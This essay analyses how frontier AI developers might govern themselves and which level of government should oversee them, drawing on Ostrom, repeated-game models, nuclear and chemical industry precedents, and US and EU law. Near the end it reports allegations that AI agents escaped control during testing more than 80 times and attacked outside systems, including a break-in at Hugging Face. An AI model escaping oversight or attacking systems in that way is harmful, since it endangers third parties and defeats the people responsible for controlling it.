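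The evidence is strongest for monitors who answer to the group. Of 28 cases with such monitors, 27 succeeded, while 8 of the 10 cases without them failed. Simply having monitors was less reliable, since 10 of the 42 groups with monitors failed.

These figures don't prove that following the principles causes success. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 95 Indian forests in which forests with guards were in worse condition, probably because villagers hired guards when a forest was already in trouble. Many cases also lacked information on several principles. Still, it would be unusual for a group that lacks so many of these features to succeed.

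Developers could supply some of what is missing by jointly hiring evaluators, agreeing on penalties and choosing an arbitrator. They would find it much harder to confine the harm, or to ensure that the benefits of caution go to whoever exercises it.

### Patience and the size of the prize

Penalties matter because meeting repeatedly is not enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose two developers have agreed to test each new generation of models thoroughly before release. Each generation is one round of a game:

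- If both keep the agreement, each gets *R* = 3.
- If both break it, each gets *P* = 1.
- If only one breaks it, that developer gets a larger payoff, *T*, in that round, and the other does worse than if both had broken it.

Suppose also that after any breach, neither developer ever keeps the agreement again. How much they care about this depends on the discount factor, *δ*, which is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. Keeping the agreement forever is worth *R*/(1 − *δ*). Breaking it is worth *T* now and *P* in every later round, or *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Keeping it is therefore at least as good if

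*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

The discount factor must be at least 0.5 (2/4) if *T* is 5, 0.8 (8/10) if *T* is 11, and 0.98 if *T* is 101.

A race to build very powerful AI may increase the payoff from cheating and shorten the game. Amodei warns that AI is increasingly helping to build its successors, so a developer that cheats once might gain a lead that its competitors could never close. Suppose a developer values profits in the next round at 95 percent of profits today, but thinks there is a 20 percent chance that somebody will have won the race by then. Its discount factor is 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76, which is enough to sustain cooperation when *T* is 5 but not when it is 11.

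Secrecy makes cooperation harder still. If a developer could cheat for two rounds before anyone noticed, *δ*² would have to reach the threshold instead of *δ*. The required discount factor would rise from 0.5 to about 0.71 for the smaller prize, and from 0.8 to about 0.89 for the larger one. Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside every company would help, because the evaluators could expose a breach sooner.

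The punishment in this game, which game theorists call a grim trigger, is also harsher than any Ostrom saw among resource users. Real groups usually punish a first offense lightly. With a discount factor of 0.9, two rounds of punishment would be enough to deter a breach when *T* is 5, but six would be necessary when *T* is 11. If a round lasts six months, six rounds would mean that neither developer tests its models properly for three years because one was careless, and the public would bear the risk. Fines, or exclusion from shared information about threats, would be much safer penalties.

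An agreement is easier to sustain among fewer developers. If each developer independently has a 90 percent chance of being patient enough to keep to it, the chance that all of them are is 59 percent in a group of five and 12 percent in a group of 20. Even in the group of five, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one is too impatient.

### The people outside the group

Self-governance by frontier developers could fail to protect the public even if every developer keeps its promises. The fishers and farmers Ostrom studied were mostly the same people who would have suffered from overfishing or water shortages, so they protected themselves by cooperating. Frontier developers would bear only a small part of the damage from an epidemic or a large cyberattack.

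Suppose a precaution would cost the developers $1 billion in total and prevent $20 billion of expected harm, of which $0.5 billion would fall on the developers. The precaution is worthwhile for society, but it would leave the developers $0.5 billion worse off as a group, so a group that considered only its own interests would reject it. Solving the collective action problem among developers therefore doesn't remove the externality, which is the harm that falls on everyone else.

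Accountable monitoring also means something different for AI. Cox and colleagues compare two forests in Nepal. In one, households paid the guards and supervised them. In the other, local authorities paid the guards, villagers couldn't oversee them, and people were beginning to take too much timber. The villagers who supervised the guards in the first forest were also the people who would lose it. An AI evaluator that answered to developers would answer to companies that profit from a lenient report. The public is the equivalent of the villagers, so Ostrom's evidence on monitoring is, if anything, a reason for evaluators to answer to someone outside the industry.

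Developers do have real reasons to be cautious. A disaster could ruin the company responsible and turn voters against the whole industry, and the worst disasters would kill executives along with everyone else. But an executive who stands to make a fortune may accept a risk that people with nothing to gain would refuse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts much of Amodei's warning about commercial races but questions whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time.

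### Competitors outside the agreement

The most useful agreements may be illegal. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell, and a promise among the leading developers to delay new models closely resembles such an agreement. A good motive may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

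Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill in July 2026 to create a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies that share information about threats, according to Jordan Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Sharing a warning about a new way to bypass safeguards is easy to defend, because it restricts nobody's products. An agreement on release dates could both protect the public and raise prices, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which purpose it served. If such agreements are necessary, a public official should have to approve each one.

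Even a legal agreement would be vulnerable to companies that hadn't joined it. Slower releases by the leaders give a newcomer time to catch up, and the leaders can't keep it out. Chinese developers are the most important case. Amodei expects that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. For example, if American companies were six months ahead and their agreement added two months to each generation of models, Chinese companies that didn't slow down would catch up after three generations.

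Open-weight models set another limit, because a developer outside the agreement could still publish the weights of a dangerous model.

### Reactors and chemical plants

Two other industries promised to police themselves after disasters, with very different results. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the American companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect every plant. Joseph Rees called his study of it *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), because the companies believed that another accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

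INPO's inspection teams included staff on loan from other companies, who knew what a well-run plant looked like. INPO kept its reports confidential but told chief executives how their plants compared with everyone else's, and a bad grade embarrassed them in front of their peers. The industry's mutual insurer also took the grades into account. Emergency shutdowns became much less common during the 1980s, but the decline can't be credited to INPO alone, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had also tightened its rules after the accident.

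Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of peer pressure on its own. INPO criticized the plant's management for years without much effect. In 1987 the Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment, and its top executives left. The inspectors had seen the problem early, but their criticism had far more effect after a government agency stopped the reactors.

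In 1984, a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American chemical trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that its members had to adopt. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members' toxic emissions between 1987 and 1996 with those of other chemical companies. They found that companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members, and that members improved more slowly than non-members.

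There was no sign that the program helped, though joining didn't necessarily make companies pollute more, since members may have differed from non-members in ways the data didn't capture. In those years the association neither required independent audits nor expelled companies that ignored the codes, so a polluter could benefit from Responsible Care's reputation without doing much to follow them.

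The White House accord looks more like Responsible Care than INPO. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). It calls for independent auditors, which early Responsible Care lacked, but has no penalties for a company that ignores them.

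Copying INPO would be difficult. Nuclear companies mostly served separate territories in the 1980s, so an inspector from one learned nothing that could take customers from another. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn a lot of commercially valuable information. Professional evaluators could do the inspecting instead, and still show each chief executive how their company compared with its competitors. The evaluators would also need the backing of a body like the Commission.

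### Sharing what they know

Developers have cooperated most readily when they had information to share. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum publishes guidance on testing and helps fund safety research, and its members agreed in 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. The Forum fits Olson's account of a small group in which a few large members pay for things that everyone can use. It does not inspect its members' work or penalize them.

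In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models to find problems that their own tests might have missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). OpenAI tested two Claude models, and Anthropic tested four of OpenAI's. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's reasoning model, o3, behaved better than Anthropic's own models in some respects, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable to simulated misuse.

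A company that publishes a result favorable to its competitor is probably trying to be honest, so this is encouraging evidence that rivals can examine each other. But the models were already on sale, and neither company could delay the other's release. Testing before release would have required them to share unreleased models, which are much more sensitive.

The cooperation over cryptography in 2026 had higher stakes. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects internet traffic. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) posted on December 5, the companies said they had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They also strengthened safeguards against their models helping to attack widely used encryption. They described no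 immediate danger to the public and supported the government's call to move quickly to newer standards, which these weaknesses do not affect.

This is the best example so far of competitors jointly handling a dangerous discovery, but conditions were unusually favorable. Both companies rely on the same encryption as everyone else, and plan to finish replacing it in their own systems by mid-2027. Like Ostrom's farmers, they would suffer if the shared resource failed. They also lost few customers by keeping the details secret.

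The government did much of the coordinating. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had been in private talks with the Trump administration since the summer. Officials asked them to pause this line of work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. In their statement, the companies cited the view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, and noted that there are laboratories outside the United States. Two of the companies had found weaknesses independently, which is some evidence for that view. If one of the two had published its methods, the other's silence would have protected little.

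VandeHei also reports that the National Security Agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Some apparently voluntary restraint may therefore be a response to official pressure that outsiders cannot see.

### Promises to hold back

Developers' record on limiting their own models is less reassuring. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised to publish safety frameworks before a summit in Paris the following February. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. In March 2025, METR counted published frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. xAI had published only a draft by the deadline and didn't finish it until August. That month, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments by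 releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was honoring them.

Most of the leading developers did what was easiest to check, though a few were somewhat late. The promise to hold back a model is harder to judge, because each company sets its own limits and can change them.

Some developers have changed their safety commitments with competitors in mind. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell short, arguing that pausing alone would achieve little if less careful companies continued. Both decisions make sense in a repeated game, where nobody wants to be the only one keeping an agreement. But if every developer's promises depend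 on what the others do, the least careful developer can release all the others from theirs.

Frameworks sometimes affect what companies release. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and limited the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule, according to VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026). These precautions are worthwhile, but each company decided for itself how long to wait and when it had done enough.

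*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) offers an explanation for how one company's example can spread without any agreement. Amodei recounts asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Once a few had done so, he writes, those companies became much more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own strategy, but the mechanism is plausible because researchers are scarce and developers compete for them. It should work best for practices that recruits can see and that require little sacrifice from the developer. A company that delayed its best model by a year might impress applicants but still fall behind its competitors.

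By the end of November, the executives who had called for restraint were asking for laws. Amodei's second essay outlines legislation that would require embedded evaluators and limit how fast companies can use AI to improve AI. VandeHei and Allen report that the legislation would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and would let the government block training or release. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable models may become before developers have shown that their safeguards work.

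David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, because large companies can afford the fixed costs of compliance and small ones can't. That concern is fair if the rules reach the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use, but weaker if the rules fall mainly on large developers, as those in California's law do. Sacks had earlier dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, but a company can sincerely want a rule for everyone and still refuse to follow it alone.

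Such a law could reduce the gain from cheating in the repeated game. If *T* is 11 and a government imposes a fine worth 6 on any developer that breaks the agreement, cheating brings in only 5, and the required discount factor falls from 0.8 back to 0.5. The developers could still write much of the agreement and help detect breaches, but they would no longer have to rely on each other's patience.

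## Which level of government should oversee what

California could impose such a fine on the developers based there, Congress on all American developers, and the EU on any company that sells in its market. A treaty could commit many governments to the same penalty. *Assignment of responsibilities and fiscal federalism* treats this kind of choice as a question of which jobs each level of government is best equipped to handle. Lawyers and economists have proposed three well-known principles for answering it, but they often conflict when applied to frontier AI.

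### Three principles

Subsidiarity is the principle that a task belongs to the lowest level of government able to do it adequately. Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union makes this a legal test. Where the EU does not have exclusive power, it may act only if the member states cannot sufficiently achieve the goal, whether nationally, regionally or locally, and the EU can achieve it better "by reason of the scale or effects of the proposed action". National failure alone does not justify EU action, because the EU might fail too. The EU has to make the case for acting, and if enough national parliaments object to a proposal, the Commission must review it.

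In *The Principle of "Fiscal Equivalence"* (1969), the economist Mancur Olson argued that the people who benefit from a public good should be the ones who pay for it. This implies drawing a government's boundaries to match the people who benefit from each good. Suppose a flood barrier costs $100 million and is worth $60 million to each of two towns. Neither town would build it alone, but a district covering both would. A government can also be too large. If a bridge costs $100 million in national taxes and is worth $120 million to a town with a tenth of the country's taxpayers, the other taxpayers would pay $90 million and get nothing, so they would probably vote against it. Applied to risks, the principle means that the people who bear a risk should have a say in whether to take it.

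Wallace Oates's 1972 decentralization theorem is about differences in what people want. It holds that local governments do at least as well as a central one if the central government would provide the same level of a good everywhere, local provision costs no more, and nothing spills over into other places. *Optimal fiscal federalism* describes the underlying trade-off as the inefficient uniformity of central provision against the cross-border spillovers of local provision.

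A small example shows how quickly spillovers can change which level of government should be in charge. Suppose residents of one state value each unit of protection at 6 and residents of another value it at 2. Reaching level *x* costs a state *x*²/2, so the next unit costs about *x*. Without spillovers, the states' best levels are 6 and 2. A central government that had to choose one level for both would choose 4, and each state's net benefit would be 2 lower than at its own best level.

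Now let a share *s* of the benefit of each state's protection reach its neighbor. The best levels become 6 + 2*s* and 2 + 6*s*, but a state that ignores its neighbor still chooses 6 or 2. The total loss from separate decisions is

(2*s*)²/2 + (6*s*)²/2 = 20*s*².

The best levels now differ by 4(1 − *s*), so a uniform level halfway between them misses each by 2(1 − *s*), and the total loss is 4(1 − *s*)². Separate decisions are better only if *s* is below about 31 percent. If the two states value protection more similarly, at 5 and 3, that limit falls to about 20 percent. When *s* is 100 percent, as it nearly is for protection against an epidemic, the uniform level causes no loss.

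These numbers are invented. Larger spillovers also don't always strengthen the case for central government. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) finds that if separate governments spend more than a central one would, larger spillovers can favor decentralization, because residents gain more from their neighbors' spending. The theorem may also exaggerate the weakness of central government, because it assumes a uniform policy when a central government can treat places differently.

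### Total effort, best effort and weakest effort

None of these principles takes account of how different governments' efforts combine. The economist Scott Barrett addresses this for global public goods, which benefit everyone and from which nobody can be excluded. Barrett (2007), in *Why Cooperate?*, distinguishes three main types:

- **Total effort.** Every contribution counts, as with cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Any level of government can help, but a higher one may have to stop the others from free riding.
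- **Best effort.** One success is enough for everyone. If a single country deflects an asteroid, the rest of the world is safe too. The task belongs to whoever is most capable, provided that they have a reason to do it.
- **Weakest effort.** This is the weakest-link problem. Polio can return from the last country that has it, so eradication has to cover every country.

Barrett treats mutual restraint, in which states agree on what they ought not to do, as a separate problem. The distinction matters for AI because a country whose developer publishes a dangerous model may be profiting from the release, and outside help won't remove that incentive. By contrast, the last country with polio usually wants to get rid of the disease, so money and vaccines may be enough.

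These principles lead to different answers about who should test whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Under subsidiarity, California should run the test if it can hire the experts. Under fiscal equivalence, everyone who could catch the disease should have a say, which means the whole world. Oates's theorem doesn't support local control here because the spillovers are almost complete, so a national government looks better than a state. Barrett's approach suggests letting the most capable institute develop the test, wherever it is, because one good test is enough for everyone.

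### Six tasks

The principles are easier to apply to particular tasks than to oversight as a whole.

| Task | Who is affected | Type of good | Level the principles suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | The developer, and anyone a thief could harm | Weakest effort, if several developers have equivalent models | National minimum standards, agreed among countries with frontier developers |
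| Testing for dangerous abilities | People everywhere | Best effort for inventing tests, weakest effort for applying them to every model | National or joint institutes that share methods |
| Limiting release | People everywhere, including those who would benefit from the model | Weakest effort and mutual restraint | International agreement with national enforcement |
| Incident response | The victims first, then anyone exposed to the same fault | Total effort for repairs, best effort for diagnosis | Local response, with a national or international center for reports |
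| Liability | Injured people and the developer | Compensation is a private good; deterrence depends on total effort | State or national courts, with a national scheme for disasters |
| Rules for local uses | Mostly local residents | A local good with few spillovers | City, state or EU member state |

The principles are most consistent for local uses of AI. If a school district lets teachers grade essays with AI, the parents of affected pupils can vote for a different school board. Communities may reasonably want different rules, and they can reverse a bad one. But a rule can still affect people outside the jurisdiction that made it. If a state requires chatbot companies to redesign a product for children, the companies may give the same version to children everywhere.

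Liability also suits lower levels of government fairly well. American states already have courts and injury law, and the victims of a faulty medical chatbot can sue where they live. But compensation fails when the damage exceeds what a company can pay. The United States dealt with this problem in nuclear power through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a federal law that now requires all reactor operators to carry insurance and to contribute to a shared fund after a large accident. A similar fund for AI would have to be at least national, because a single state couldn't easily make every developer contribute.

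Incident response needs more than one level. A hospital's staff can disconnect an infected computer in minutes, whereas officials in Washington may know nothing about the hospital. But the staff can't tell whether the same model has attacked other hospitals, so someone has to receive reports from all of them and contact the developer, which may be the only party able to stop the model.

For model weights, fiscal equivalence conflicts with the need for secrecy. A thief could use stolen weights against people in any country, so by that principle a worldwide body should set the security standard. But if that body held details of every developer's defenses, thieves would have another place to steal them from. National intelligence agencies also track foreign spies and may not want to share what they know. Governments would probably do better to agree on a minimum standard and each inspect their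 own developers than to create a world inspectorate.

Testing involves a different conflict, between invention and redundancy. Funding the most capable institute makes sense if the goal is to invent a test, but redundancy requires a second team with different blind spots. Smaller governments could therefore do more good by funding another testing method than by copying the leading institute on a small budget.

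Limiting the release of frontier models is the hardest task to assign because no existing government represents everyone affected. Americans make up about 4 percent of the world's population, so nearly everyone at risk would have no representation in a decision by Congress. A UN body could represent far more people but has no power to stop a developer. For irreversible harms, it seems better to rely on a capable national government now and seek international agreement than to wait for an authority that represents everyone affected. The drawback is that people in other countries would depend on a government they can't vote out.

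### The American dispute over pre-emption

Some of these conflicts are easier to resolve if the higher level sets a minimum, which American lawyers call a floor, and lets lower levels demand more. A federal law can also set a ceiling, which stops states from going further. Pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law, has been at the center of the American dispute over AI since 2025.

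Congress twice considered restricting states' power to regulate AI before it had a frontier AI law of its own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Supporters tried again that autumn to restrict the states, this time through the annual defense bill, and a bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposed them. *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) gives the coalition's argument that states must be able to use existing laws and develop new approaches, especially to protect children.

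President Trump then acted without Congress, through an executive order on December 11, 2025. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. He also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with burdensome laws, and asked for a legislative proposal to override conflicting state laws, except on matters such as child safety.

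The order itself can't repeal a state law. Federal law overrides state law under the Constitution, but Congress has to pass that law or authorize an agency to make rules with the same effect. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal move toward pre-emption since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC's position is a little too broad as a general rule, because Congress can give agencies that power, but it is stronger here because Congress has passed no frontier AI law that does so.

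### What the federal bills would displace

The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a draft in June 2026, would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that states could still regulate how people use or deploy AI. In return, large frontier developers would have federal safety duties, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations.

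The draft broadly follows the principles above, because the effects of developing a model spread much further than those of using one in a local school. But the boundary between development and use is hard to draw, since a duty to test a model before release affects both how the developer builds it and when people can use it. According to a document from Trahan's office, the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and state attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards. Roll Call notes that the draft itself makes no distinction between federalizing a law and pre-empting it.

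Letting states enforce a federal rule is a compromise. Congress alone would decide what developers must do, but state attorneys general could sue developers even if the president didn't want the rule enforced. States would still lose the power to impose new duties when they saw a danger that Congress had overlooked.

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. Its sponsors want uniform national standards for transparency, audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, to avoid a patchwork of state regulation (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). According to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026), a Commerce Department official would write the detailed rules, license independent auditors and evaluate incident reports, which state attorneys general could also choose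 to receive. The official could also adjust the computing threshold for which models the law covers, as the Commission can under the AI Act.

Anthropic circulated its own bill confidentially in Congress until Politico published it on October 16. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would not have needed a license, and that the government could have blocked a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

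Proof of imminent catastrophe is a difficult standard to meet for frontier AI, because officials may have good evidence that a model could help somebody make a weapon without knowing that anyone is about to try. An emergency suspension that lapses unless a court approves it would guard against arbitrary orders without requiring that proof.

### The case for one national rule, and against it

Supporters of federal pre-emption can argue that without it, the strictest state regulates the whole country, because a developer trains one model for everybody. Congress is the only legislature that represents all Americans. The federal government also has classified information about foreign threats and can hire one team of specialists instead of competing with states for them. If a developer had to satisfy fifty incompatible procedures, its safety staff might spend their time on paperwork instead of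 finding dangers.

Opponents reply that Congress could remove state protections without providing equally good ones. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the June draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum and prevent states from addressing new harms. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but argued that a national standard should provide at least as much protection as it pre-empts. The industry would also have fewer legislatures to persuade, and a federal mistake would apply nationwide.

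Opponents of pre-emption have the better argument about the patchwork so far, because the enacted frontier laws are so similar that a developer that meets the shortest reporting deadline meets them all. The case for pre-emption would be much stronger if the laws contradicted each other, for example if one state required a company to publish a document that another required it to keep secret.

The three-year limit in the June draft is better than a permanent ban, but three years is a long time in this field. At METR's latest estimate, AI time horizons would double ten times in that period. A safer federal law would override state duties only where it replaces them with something at least as strict, and would let states act on dangers it doesn't cover.

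The November elections gave Democrats control of both houses from January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature. The president wants pre-emption and the new majority is likely to want stricter duties, so an agreement would probably have to include some of both. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full text to follow. By early December Congress had passed none of these bills, and the state laws remained in force or on schedule to take effect.

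### When the center does not act

States often justify their laws by saying that Congress has done nothing. The three principles don't quite cover this situation, because they are based on the assumption that the level of government that could do a task best will do it. Until Congress acts, the choice is between state rules and no rules.

Critics reply that California then sets rules for people who cannot vote there. About eight in nine Americans live outside the state and have no say in its laws. This objection is a fair application of fiscal equivalence, but its strength depends on how a rule's costs and benefits are distributed.

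Suppose a safety rule costs customers across the country $100 million a year and prevents $150 million of expected harm. If both are spread evenly, Californians pay about $11 million and gain about $17 million, so they favor the rule, and other Americans gain in the same proportion. If the costs exceeded the benefits, Californians would lose too and would reject the rule. Now suppose a second rule also costs $100 million, but its only benefit is to protect the jobs of Californian screenwriters, which is worth $17 million to the state. Californians would still favor it, while everyone else would pay about $89 million and get no benefit.

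Rules against catastrophes are more like the first case, since an epidemic would spread across state lines. California may even be too lenient, because the developers' jobs and tax payments are concentrated there but the risk extends beyond the state. The calculation assumes that people in different states judge the danger alike. If Texans think it is small and would prefer faster progress, they have a real grievance.

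Americans in other states can't vote in California, but they elect members of Congress, who can override the state's rule. Without that rule, they would live with the decisions of companies, which they don't elect either. The Supreme Court has been fairly tolerant of state laws with effects elsewhere. In 2023 it upheld California's rules on how farmers raise pigs, although almost all the pork sold in the state came from other states. California has a stronger territorial claim over AI companies than over those farmers, because most of the leading American developers are based there.

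### California's suit against OpenAI

California tested that claim on November 16, 2026, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances, meaning activities that endanger the community. It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous, and that it misled the public about its safeguards. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from the risky conduct.

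OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet decided which account is right.

Much of the alleged harm was outside California. The complaint refers to foreign government databases containing health information, and argues that OpenAI's testing threatens any computer connected to the internet. A few days earlier, four nonprofits had sued five frontier developers under the same unfair competition law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists alleged targets of AI agents at a university in New Mexico, the police in Philadelphia, the state of Georgia and an Australian health database. If either suit succeeds, a San Francisco judge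 could protect all these places.

Other state lawsuits fit the usual division of work better. Boone reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm that ChatGPT had allegedly done to children and other users. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, stresses the claim that OpenAI deceived and endangered Floridians. A state has an obvious right to protect its own residents from a product they use. California's case, by contrast, concerns experiments that OpenAI ran before it had a product to sell, and the potential victims include people who have never used its models.

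The investigation shows why a second authority can be useful. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Even a large state with a direct interest in the company had trouble getting the full record.

The suit is a poor substitute for a regulator. OpenAI is right that other developers had similar incidents, and an order against one company wouldn't bind the rest. A judge who ordered better isolation of models would have to rely on experts hired by the two sides, and might need to revise the order as the models changed. An agency could write one rule for all developers and update it. But California could sue under existing laws, while an agency would need new legislation.

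Pre-emption might not end such cases. The June draft would displace laws that specifically regulate AI development, but neither of California's two laws mentions AI. OpenAI could still argue that using them to control its tests amounts to regulating development. Congress would need to state clearly whether general laws survive, or judges would have to decide case by case.

### How the EU divides the work

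In the EU, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has exclusive power over general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most uses. If a national authority can't get the information it needs about the model behind a product, it can ask the AI Office for help.

This division fits the principles fairly well. Frontier models affect every member state and few experts can evaluate them, so 27 separate inspections would waste effort, but a national labor inspector knows more than Brussels about how local employers hire. The division also avoids a problem with the EU's data protection law, under which the country where a company has its main European base leads most cross-border enforcement. That made Ireland responsible for many of the largest American technology companies, and critics complained for years that it moved too slowly.

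The boundary is less clear when one company makes both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The Act lets the AI Office supervise such products, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed giving the Office exclusive authority over most of them. This would prevent two authorities from examining the same system separately, but it would also bring more everyday uses under central control, and the case for central control is weaker for those uses.

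The EU centralizes rulemaking for local uses of AI more than the Obernolte-Trahan draft would, though it leaves most of the enforcement to its member states. The EU writes most of the rules on uses, and the AI Act generally prevents member states from adding restrictions of their own, except for laws that give workers better protection. Under the draft, American states could keep writing their own laws on how people use AI.

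Security is divided more awkwardly between the EU and its member states. The AI Office can require a developer to protect its model weights, but the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. If a French intelligence service learned that foreign spies were targeting a developer, it could decide how much to tell the Office. The Office may therefore know less about the attackers than member states do, even though it sets the security standard.
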